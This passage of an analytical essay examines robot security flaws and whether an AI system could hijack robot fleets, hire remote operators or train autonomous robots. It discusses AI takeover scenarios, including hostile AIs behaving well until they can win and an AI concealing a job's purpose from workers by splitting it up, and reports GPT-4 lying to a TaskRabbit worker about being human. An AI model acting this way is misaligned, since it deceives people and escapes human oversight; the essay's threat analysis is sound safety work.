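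The Bluetooth flaw looks like carelessness, because a maker that can already send its robots new software over the Internet gains little from a backdoor that works only at close range. Makris asked whether Unitree had put such flaws in "on purpose" or through "sloppy development" and found both answers equally bad, which is true for the owner of a hijacked robot.

Many makers collect status reports like the G1's for maintenance, and these reports don't give attackers a way into the robot. Unitree's proven fault is that it collected them without asking. Secretly sending video would be surveillance, but nobody has demonstrated that the G1 does this. The US communications regulator nevertheless put Unitree on its national security list in July 2026, after the Pentagon had linked the company to Chinese military technology, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved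 security questions*.

### Vacuum cleaners, toys and a military robot dog

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his new DJI robot vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could steer it with a PlayStation controller. The servers then treated him as the owner of thousands of other people's vacuums (Lichtenberg, 2026). In August, Azdoufal showed a reporter that he could also get into the servers behind Eiliko, a talking toy robot. He made the reporter's own toy say that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident.

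The table lists these two cases, from Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) and TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), and two more from Modern Robotics & A.I.

| Robot | Robots within reach | What an outsider could do | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | nearly 7,000 in 24 countries | watch, listen, steer | fixed on 8 and 10 February |
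| Shark vacuums | perhaps 674,000, tested on two | steer, and on some models watch | fixed by 20 July |
| Eiliko toy | about 68,000 | read conversations, change what the toy says | would not answer questions |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 dog | those with one version of the control app | watch, steer, lock out the operator | no fix reported |

DJI, Shark and Unitree made much the same mistake. Their cloud services checked whether a customer or robot was genuine, but not which robots they were allowed to control. DJI's Romo had already earned three security certifications, according to the company's *Security and Continuous Improvement*. DJI says its own staff found the flaw in late January and that it saw no evidence of misuse.

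Researchers found all these flaws, and none of the reports describes criminals using them. But a new public database suggests that such flaws are common. Of its 255 records on robots, 65% describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or any action by the user. Only half of the robot records have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records on AI software.

### Defenses and their costs

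*Mutual authentication* means that the robot cryptographically verifies the operator's identity, and the operator's station verifies the robot's. The check takes one or two round trips at the start of a call, which adds less than a fifth of a second between Manila and Tokyo. The main inconvenience is managing the keys, because every robot needs its own and somebody has to replace keys when an operator leaves or a robot gets a new computer.

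Encryption requires even fewer resources. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the data on an ordinary computer, memory use rose by about 3 megabytes and processor load didn't noticeably increase. Many current processors can encrypt over a gigabyte a second, and four compressed camera feeds produce only about 2.5 megabytes a second, although Bonaci and colleagues doubted that encryption could keep up with video. Encryption can't prevent an attacker from delaying or dropping messages, though, and it doesn't protect against someone at the operator's station who has the right keys.

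Limits on force and speed inside the robot work even then, because they apply to every command, whoever sends it. A moving robot's energy is

*E* = ½ × *m* × *v*²

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Halving the speed limit cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but long movements take twice as long. The limits also have to be in a part that remote updates can't rewrite, so a technician must visit the robot to change them. Bonaci and colleagues suggested another local limit, on the number of commands per second, set higher than any operator would need.

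A physical stop button cuts power to the motors without relying on software, but someone has to be beside the robot to press it, and a humanoid that suddenly loses power falls over. A stop command sent over the network needs the same authentication as any other command. Otherwise, unauthorized people can trigger it, as they could on the Raven II and the Vision 60.

Logs that the maker can't alter would help to settle arguments like the one over the Go1. One method gives each entry *e*ᵢ a short digital fingerprint *h*ᵢ, which depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint:

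*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

*H* is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an owner who has kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. The robot could still fail to record a remote session, so the owner should also log connections on their own router. Detailed logs take up storage, and in a private home they create another record of the household.

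Finally, a company can give each group of robots its own network and keys. If it divided 300 stores into ten equal groups, a stolen account would give access to only 30 stores. But each operator could then help only the stores in one group, so queues would grow. Giving an operator access to one robot at a time, only until the call ends, keeps most of the benefit of a shared pool. An owner can also isolate robots by putting them on their own Wi-Fi and switching off Bluetooth. Even that is awkward with Unitree's robots: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum.

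### What a hijacked fleet would give an AI

An AI system that hijacked a fleet would get robots without hiring, paying or persuading anyone. In 2026, AI systems became much better at finding the flaws needed for such an attack. In December, Anthropic reported that its Claude models, given no hints, had found 11 of 21 known errors of a kind that older tools often miss. They also found more than a hundred previously unknown errors in one component of Linux, the operating system that many robots run on, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports.

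In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI agent on the G1's processor. It mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's cloud and listed possible ways in. The cloud rejected its anonymous login, and the researchers stopped it from trying the robot's credentials, so it planned a break-in but didn't complete one. Today's AI agents would probably get further. Robot makers can use the same agents to find flaws in their robots before attackers do, but this helps only if they also fix those flaws in the robots they have already sold.

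Keeping control of hijacked robots would be much harder than taking it. People would notice a humanoid walking off to do someone else's work, its battery lasts only a few hours, and its owner can unplug the charger. Most of Unitree's humanoids are also in the wrong place, since 74% of them went to universities, research institutes and individual developers in 2025, according to Humanoid.guide. A hijacker gets only the robot's body and the skills already installed, so any further dexterity has to come from elsewhere. Maintaining a power grid for months would also require spare parts and repairs for the robots, which owners would be unlikely to supply once they had lost control of them.

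Secret access can last much longer, as the Go1 shows, so hijacking suits spying or a single act of sabotage better than sustained work. The maker can quickly end a mass takeover through the same cloud that made it possible, as DJI did without its customers having to do anything. But Makris warns that an attacker could block a robot's updates, and the Vision 60's flaws could keep its operator from regaining control. Someone then has to switch the robot off in person, which takes a moment in a shop but could take days across a network of unstaffed substations.

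## Could an AI hire remote operators?

If an AI system hijacked a robot, the robot would still lack dexterity, and its owner would want it back. The AI could avoid both problems by renting robots and paying people to operate them remotely, as any company can. Several researchers have argued that an AI without a body could get physical work done through people, but they hardly mention remote operators.

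### Three accounts of the missing hands

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky discusses how AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He imagines AIs that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for a year. In his scenario, these AIs make money, recruit human allies and "tele-operate robots" themselves. The allies mainly rent servers and own property on the AIs' behalf, and Karnofsky says little about manual work.

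Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks in the essay, said in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that once AI has made brainpower abundant, hands are "probably the most scarce thing". He proposes that untrained workers on site wear headsets and carry smartphones, through which an AI would watch and coach each movement. If hand movements are only about a tenth of today's work, as Shulman supposes, moving people out of other tasks could multiply manual labour by ten. Those workers would then build robots, perhaps a billion human-sized ones a year if the car industry converted its factories. He mentions telepresence only in passing, and expects AIs to operate remotely controllable equipment themselves.

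Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and eventually very small machines take over. In the first stage, they expect physical output to rise about tenfold, because workers become twice as productive, firms are three times as well run, and twice as many people do manual jobs. This stage could come early because it needs no progress in robotics. It doesn't include human teleoperation. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Davidson kept the same order. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also describes workers coached by phone as a possible step before AI-controlled robots.

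A good reason to leave operators out is that they are useful to an AI only while robots are fairly common but the software that controls robot hands is still poor. Without robots, operators have nothing to operate, and an AI that can control robots well doesn't need them.

Hiring remote operators also wouldn't make an AI independent of people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with their factories, mines and robots, can keep growing without any human labour. Such systems would carry on if a plague killed everyone, while robots run by operators in Manila would stop within the hour. Operators could make an AI less dependent on the people near a power station or data centre, but the AI would then depend on the operators, at least until their work had trained the robots to do without them.

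For this arrangement to work, the AI must be able to pay and make contracts, alone or through a company. Operators must be available by the hour, and robots must be where the work is. The AI must also be able to describe and check the work remotely, and the people involved must keep cooperating.

### Money and contracts

Karnofsky suggested in a footnote that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and wire money itself. By 2026, AI agents were running small businesses. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in such roles, gave one called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent hiring for Andon's café screened applications, interviewed applicants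 by phone and made offers without human help.

AI agents have so far been better at spending money than earning it. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Stockholm café where an agent called Mona had a budget of $21,000. In about a month, Mona spent more than $16,000, including on 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Karnofsky expected AIs to earn money from research and financial trading, which probably suit them better than running a café.

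Luna's $100,000 would not buy much teleoperated work either. It would cover one humanoid at $71,000 and about 4,800 hours of an operator's time at $6 an hour. At a task-time ratio of 3, the operator would do as much in that time as a person on site does in 1,600 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. The robot would remain available afterwards if it still worked.

An AI can do most of an employer's work while a company remains the legal employer. Luna, an AI store manager, has two workers who are legally employees of Andon Labs, according to Fortune. In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed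 the recommendation and carried it out.

The law is less clear about an AI with no company behind it. A program can't be anyone's legal employer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, suggests that agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, might treat both the AI and the person it hires as agents in a chain of command. That helps only if the chain has a person or company at the top to hold responsible.

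### Operators by the hour

The software of Tokyo's store robots already calls operators in Manila thousands of times a day without a manager's approval. But people negotiated the contract for this service, and the operators handle only one customer's robots.

Aktoria, a startup that sells operators' time to robot makers, comes closest to an open market. Y Combinator's *Aktoria Robotics* describes a 24-hour network of trained operators into which robotics companies "plug in". New customers book a call with the founders, whose team has six people, although the slogan "Human as API" suggests that a program could order an operator as easily as computing time. An AI agent that can interview a barista by phone could probably handle that call too. The harder requirement is already having robots, since Aktoria supplies only the people.

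A broker would know which company hired it, but not who makes that company's decisions. The broker has to learn the robot's controls and train operators for the task, and the owner of the building also knows who brought the robot in. These checks identify the customer much better than an odd-job website can. But Andon Market is a real shop with a lease and a legal employer, so an ordinary background check would find nothing wrong with it. A broker that wants to know whether a person is in charge has to ask for someone who is responsible for the instructions, and occasionally check with them.

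### Listings and completed jobs

The best-known early case of an AI dealing with a hired worker dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. The test was whether GPT-4 could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher used TaskRabbit for the model, so the test showed that GPT-4 could persuade a worker but not that it could hire one by itself.

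RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people without such an intermediary. Agents can connect their software to it, search profiles, post tasks and pay. The website holds the money until the customer approves the work. By December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page didn't list how many jobs had been completed.

Two studies have counted the listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) used those visible on one day in February. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) used listings collected on 31 May, excluding advertisements and other entries that offered no task.

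| Study | Listings | Signs of an AI customer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Deshkumar, February | 303 | 99 came through software connections | 37 completed, only 2 of them with a worker on record |
| YeckehZaare, May | 779 | 72 carried the label "agent" or "bot" | 404 cancelled |

Neither count of AI customers is reliable. In February, the website labelled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all 99 that came through software, so the 72 in May may be too low. But people can post through software too, so the 99 may be too high. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé for *Hire a human* (2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The agents usually work for a company or developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

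People do complete some jobs. In October, someone in Budapest held up a sign for two hours for $70. It read "An AI hired me for this job", though the customer was Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the website. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, with no reason given in the listing.

A WIRED reporter offered to work for $5 an hour and earned no money in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers for a startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. YeckehZaare found even less work on two of RentAHuman's rivals, with one listing on the first and none on the second.

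These cases show that software can find, instruct and pay a person. No AI in these cases hired people for its own purposes, and none of the jobs involved operating a robot.

### Robots where the work is

On RentAHuman, an account connected as an AI agent offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, with exact positions for the screws and cameras, and explained, "I need a body." Thirty-one people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar think the technical detail and rapid posting fit an AI author, but they can't rule out a person.

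Robots are far scarcer than people willing to operate them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that under 100,000 humanoids had ever been built by May 2025. A robot that works three shifts, or 6,000 hours a year, at a task-time ratio of 3 does 2,000 hours' worth of work, about as much as one full-time employee. Together, those humanoids could therefore replace at most 100,000 people, which would take 300,000 operators. RentAHuman alone claims more than twice that many profiles. Factories also install hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but most are fixed in place and can't move to equipment that needs repair.

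Shulman's converted car factories would end the shortage of robots. But in his scenario, AI has already made robots' control software excellent by then, so the new robots would need no human operators. Operators would matter most if factories produced millions of robots before software could control them dexterously. Current evidence doesn't clearly show which will come first. Robots have quickly become reliable at a few familiar tasks, but repairing damaged equipment remains difficult for them, so operators would probably be useful for longest in repair work.

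Another objection is that robots need people nearby to repair them. In the experiment with 96 AgiBot robots, the fleet had a fault about every 22 minutes. If each repair took 20 minutes, one technician would be busy nearly all the time, so three could cover three shifts. Operated remotely at a ratio of 3, the same fleet would do the work of 96 people. Teleoperation could therefore cut the number of people needed on site from 96 to about three, plus anyone who delivers spare parts, but the site would still stop if those three left. Operators could perhaps use one robot to repair another, but engineers would have to design the robots for that, as JET's engineers did for rescues.

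### Describing and checking the work

The simplest check on a hired worker is a photograph. Of the listings YeckehZaare examined, 37% asked for photos and 27% for video as proof that the job was done. A photo can confirm that someone held a sign, but not that a bolt is tight or that a cable makes good contact.

A robot's recordings are much better proof, because an AI could replay the whole job and compare it with earlier successes. But the AgiBot experiment relied on people to mark every attempt as a success or failure. Recordings also don't help much when the sensors miss something important, such as a hairline crack behind a panel.

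Jobs with standard objects are easy to describe, but it is hard to describe a job when nobody knows what is wrong. At JET, a wall tile that needed only a slight adjustment to its mounting once delayed operators for 28 minutes. An AI could not have included that adjustment in its original instructions. It would have to work out the problem with the operator from the same pictures, or leave it to the operator's judgment.

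Long projects also require the AI to remember what it has already ordered and decided. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes none. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects this happened because older orders had dropped out of the text the model could take in at once. Better record-keeping would probably prevent most such mistakes, so they reflect how these agents were set up in 2026 more than any permanent limit on AI managers.

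### A remote operator or a person on the spot

For most one-off jobs, an AI would do better to hire someone on site. That person can climb stairs, feel whether a screw is cross-threaded and walk round to the back of the machine. At a task-time ratio of 3, matching that person's output takes three operators and a robot. Using a robot for RentAHuman's examples, such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a parcel, would make little sense if someone first had to deliver the robot to the address.

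Coaching makes hiring someone on site even more attractive. An AI with a specialist's knowledge can pass it to a labourer through a headset, so it needs neither the specialist nor a robot. Davidson and Hadshar put American labourers' pay at $13 to $26 an hour. By the earlier estimate for a robot on one shift, an operator is cheaper only than people who cost more than $27 an hour, even at a ratio of 1.5. A coached labourer would usually cost less than that, even with some overhead. But a beginner who has been told exactly how a weld should look may still lack the steady hands to make it.

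A remote operator has the advantage over an on-site worker when the site already has robots and is dangerous or closed to people. The same is true when many sites each need a few minutes of help a day, as in the Tokyo stores. An on-site worker would spend most of the day waiting or travelling, while a pool of remote operators can switch sites in seconds. If an operator resigns or falls ill, another can take over without travelling.

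Remote operators also produce recordings that robots can learn from. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a coached worker wearing a head camera also produces training data, although that data doesn't include robot commands.

Operators and people on the spot also differ in how much they learn about the purpose of a job. An operator sees only what the cameras show, and a pool may give each call to a different person, so perhaps nobody follows the project from start to finish. People on the spot also accept tasks without knowing what they are for, as the walker in Porto did, but unlike an operator, they can look around, talk to the neighbours and notice what kind of building they are in.

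### Whether people would keep cooperating

Finding willing people seems to be the easiest condition to meet in ordinary circumstances. Hundreds of thousands of people have created profiles on a website that advertises AIs as customers, and Andon's employees take instructions from an agent over a messaging app. They have little reason to refuse, since the work is legal and the company behind the agent pays them.

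Operators would be much less certain to cooperate if the AI were doing something they objected to. Direct control requires a clear view of the work, so an operator who plugs in cables for a month will know that the robot is in a data centre. Operators who share an office, as those in Manila do, can compare what they have seen. The recordings that make their work valuable for training would also give investigators a detailed account of it. The AI could hide some of a job's purpose by dividing it into small pieces, but with smaller pieces, new operators would have to make sense of an unfamiliar scene more often.

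In an open conflict between an AI and a government, remote operators would be an especially weak form of help for the AI. The government could halt the robots by freezing the payments, cutting the connection or ordering the broker to stop. An on-site worker coached through a headset could at least finish the job without it.

Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well as long as they are likely to lose, and meanwhile to gain money, property and influence through business that looks normal. If so, an AI would need operators to cooperate only during that period, when nobody would have a reason to stop the operators. Whether it could manage without them afterwards would depend on how much the robots had learned from their work.

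## Could an AI use them to train autonomous robots?

Robot companies already train policies on their operators' work, and an AI system that hired operators could use the same methods. It would mainly replace the engineers, who choose tasks, write instructions, judge recordings, train policies and decide which corrections are worth paying for. AI agents took on several of these jobs in experiments in 2025 and 2026, but no agent in the experiments described below directed remote operators.

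### Agents that train robot arms

In the most complete test, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (*ENPIRE*, 2026) used eight workstations, each with two robot arms and its own coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software. They had the agents train the arms to push a T-shaped block into position, put pins into small holes, insert a graphics processor into its socket and cut a zip tie.

In the first stage, people supplied a few minutes of video of successes and failures, and the agents wrote programs that judged each attempt and put the objects back afterwards. One program judged whether a zip tie was fastened by checking from two camera angles that the strap passed through the head. In the second stage, the agents worked alone. They read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robots, studied the recordings and copied each other's successful changes.

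The agents reached a 99% success rate on the block, the pins and the zip tie, but a robot had eight tries at each task. A policy that succeeded on 44% of independent tries would also reach 99%. The robot could react to its last failure, which means its tries weren't independent and its first-try rate may have been higher or lower than 44%.

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI all solved the block task in simulation by writing control programs, but two of the three failed with a real block, whose friction and movement varied from trial to trial.

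Adding robots saved time but used each robot less efficiently. The block task took about five hours with one robot and two hours with eight, so total robot time rose from about five hours to 16. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's results and less running the robots. An AI with 10,000 robots therefore could not expect to learn a task anywhere near 10,000 times as fast as with one.

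Agents can also invent practice tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes simulated training environments. A full run costs about $15 in model fees but takes 24 hours on eight graphics processors, because the only way to test whether an environment is useful is to train a policy in it.

Software can also do part of an operator's training. Agarwal and colleagues hope that later versions of their phone platform will train newcomers and select recordings without staff.

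### Claude and the beach ball

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to the company's Claude model took about half as long as the team without it, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025).

Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer Claude model working alone. It finished four of them in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands.

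Claude still didn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. The employees' programs had also failed, but with a hand controller and some practice, the employees could nudge the ball back to the start because they saw it go off course and adjusted the next push. An AI in this position would have a good reason to hire an operator. The AI could set up an unfamiliar robot in minutes, and the operator would supply the corrections its program lacked and recordings of them.

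That reason may not hold for long. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better tools. However, none of the tasks involved training a policy for the robot's own movements.

### Judging the recordings

An AI employer would have far more recordings than people could watch. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 AI judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when judging whether robots had completed their tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge recognizes and the share of failures it recognizes.

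Suppose the judge approves 77% of successful attempts and rejects 77% of failed ones. The operators in AgiBot's experiment succeeded about 81% of the time. If the AI kept only the attempts that the judge approved, failures would drop from 19% of the data to about 7%, and the AI would lose 23% of the successful attempts. That would be useful, but once a robot fails only 1% of the time, the same judge would raise about 30 false alarms for every failure it caught. The AI would then need a much better judge, or people, to find the remaining failures.

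Each judge in *ENPIRE* was built for one task, which probably makes it more accurate, but the judges needed human examples. Badly written instructions are another problem. In one analysis that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of failed attempts involved a success test that contradicted the instruction or required something it didn't mention. Operators who followed such instructions perfectly would still fail, and the AI might discard good recordings.

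Choosing the next correction could be easier, since fleet software already ranks robots by how uncertain their policies are. A language model could also use information that cameras don't provide. For example, if a drink maker gave notice that a bottle would change shape next month, the model could have operators practise with the new bottle beforehand.

### 10,000 robots and 28,000 operators

Suppose an AI had operators directly control 10,000 robots for 16 hours a day. That makes 160,000 robot-hours a day, which 20,000 operators could cover in eight-hour shifts. To run the robots seven days a week with operators working 40 hours each, the AI would need 28,000 operators.

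At the reported Manila wages of $1.44 to $1.82 an hour, the operators would cost $230,000 to $290,000 a day. At the $6 an hour assumed earlier, which includes equipment, connections and supervision, they would cost $960,000 a day. The robots, which cost $71,000 each and last three years, would add about $650,000 a day. The total would be roughly $590 million a year, excluding repairs and buildings.

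If operators recorded for 47% of the robots' time and the AI rejected half the recordings, as in the earlier cost estimate, the fleet would produce 37,600 usable hours of training data a day. It would match all public robot data in about half a day. Companies have much larger collections, but they made them mostly without robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a model from the Chinese electronics company, learned from over 100,000 hours, an amount the fleet would record in 3 days. Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours (13 days for the fleet), and AgiBot's subsidiary Maniformer says it has over a million (27 days).

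Robots would be much harder to get than operators. Makers shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) expected more than 50,000 for the whole year.

Other counts differ, perhaps because analysts disagree about which machines are humanoids. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint gave a figure of over 22,000 and TechNode (2026) gave about 19,100. For 2025, IDC (2026) counted over 18,000, while *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) cites just over 13,000.

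| Input | Needed | Supply | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 28,000 | 1.9 million outsourcing workers in the Philippines | 1.5% |
| Humanoids of any kind | 10,000 | 38,000 shipped in nine months | 26% |
| Humanoids sold for factory and warehouse work | 10,000 | about 4,000 shipped in six months | 250% |

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection, and many were small. So an AI that needed 10,000 robots for industrial work would run short of suitable robots long before it ran short of operators or, if a rich company backed it, money.

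The next shortage would probably be of variety in the training data. If all 10,000 robots stocked the same drinks, they would soon record little that was new. In AgiBot's experiment, adding robots eventually stopped helping on two tasks. The fleet would also need technicians, because at AgiBot's fault rate, one of the 10,000 robots would break down every 13 seconds. If each repair took 20 minutes, about 95 technicians would be working at any moment, and more would be needed if the robots were spread over many sites.

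### What the recordings would leave out

A robot can't learn from contact that it doesn't sense. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, let an agent that controlled a simulated arm rewrite its own instructions. It then passed 18 to 42 more of 99 unseen tests than before, mainly because it learned to finish with fewer calls to its language model. But the improved versions hit the table seven times, always with a part of the finger 12 millimetres below the tip. The robot's tools reported only the tip's position, so the agent couldn't discover the cause.

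Remote operators' recordings also don't contain the resistance that a hand would feel from a crooked screw. Better sensors would help. The agents in *ENPIRE* used the force of the gripper's motor to detect slipping objects.

Recordings of ordinary work would also contain almost nothing about repairing the robots, because technicians would do that by hand. The AI could ask the technicians to wear cameras.

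Even a fleet this large would record few examples of rare failures. If a problem occurs once in a million robot-hours, recording it 100 times would take more than a year and a half.

Nobody can record work on a machine that doesn't exist yet. An AI could build a simulation from the design drawings, but the drawings don't show how a cable will sag or how tightly the finished parts will fit. If the AI's robots were building new kinds of factories, the AI might need operators again for every new kind of machine.

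### Years or weeks?

Some researchers expect the physical world to keep the transition slow, even if the AI is very capable. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Improves the Robot?* why trial and error is harder for robots than for software. A robot sees only part of what happened, and the same action can have different results, so testing each change takes many trials. Objects have to go back to their starting positions after each trial, parts wear out, and some mistakes are irreversible. In the work they surveyed, they found no robot that had demonstrably become better at improving itself.

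Manufacturing the robots could add years. IDC expects makers to ship about 510,000 humanoids in 2030. If each worked three shifts at human speed, they would do the work of about 1.5 million people, fewer than the Philippine outsourcing industry employs. But such forecasts assume ordinary customers, and the forecasts change quickly. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 Chinese shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 during the year. An investor quoted by Chan says that makers aren't mass-producing humanoids because demand is weak, so an AI with enough money could speed up production just by ordering robots.

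Others think that better learning methods will make most of the fleet unnecessary. Generalist AI says in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The company's later model, GEN-1, needs about one hour of robot data to learn a new task and succeeds up to 99% of the time, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). Some agents need no demonstrations. One in *CaP-X* (2026) writes control programs without training and comes close to human reliability on several tasks.

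If GEN-1's figure held generally, an AI could teach its robots 10,000 tasks with 10,000 usable hours of data. A hundred robots and 280 operators could record those hours in 27 days. The AI would not need a fifth of the year's humanoids or a city-sized workforce to operate them.

However, Generalist admits that some jobs need more than 99% success, as The Robot Report notes. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts still needs people nearby or on call. How much data it takes to get from there to one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 depends on *b*, the speed of learning in the earlier model of intervention rates. If the failure rate is 1% after the first 10,000 hours, then

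hours needed = 10,000 × (1% / target rate)^(1/*b*)

The table shows how long the full fleet of 10,000 robots would take to record that much.

| Target failure rate | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 months | 7 days | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 3,400 years | 6 months | 27 days |

If *b* is 0.3, the failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in data, and hired labour alone could never make the robots reliable enough. The other two values are close to the earlier estimates for AgiBot's grocery robots and Waymo's test cars, but they may be too optimistic for 10,000 different jobs. An AI that chose its data well or found a better training method could raise *b*, which would help much more than extra robots.

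### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be measured failure rates well below 1%, on tasks and in buildings that were not in the training data, along with the amount of data used to reach them. If ten times the data cut failures nearly tenfold, the AI would probably need to hire operators for only a short time. If it only halved them, the AI would need operators for many years or a different method.

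Researchers could also give an AI and a team of engineers the same robots, operators and number of hours, and compare the policies they produce. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between successive versions of a robot's own training procedure, with an independent evaluator. Yang and Xu tried this in simulation, and the agent's revised procedure produced better results than the original, but each was run only three times, so the difference could have been chance.

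A third sign would be the number of operator-hours that each new machine requires. In *ENPIRE*, the agents' notes from the pin task helped them learn to seat the graphics processor, which suggests that later tasks may need less work, although those two tasks are fairly similar. If the hundredth unfamiliar machine took almost as many hours as the first, the AI would need operators for as long as it kept building new machines. Repairs would be a good test of this, since a robot can master pins and phone boxes and still be unable to fix a seized pump.
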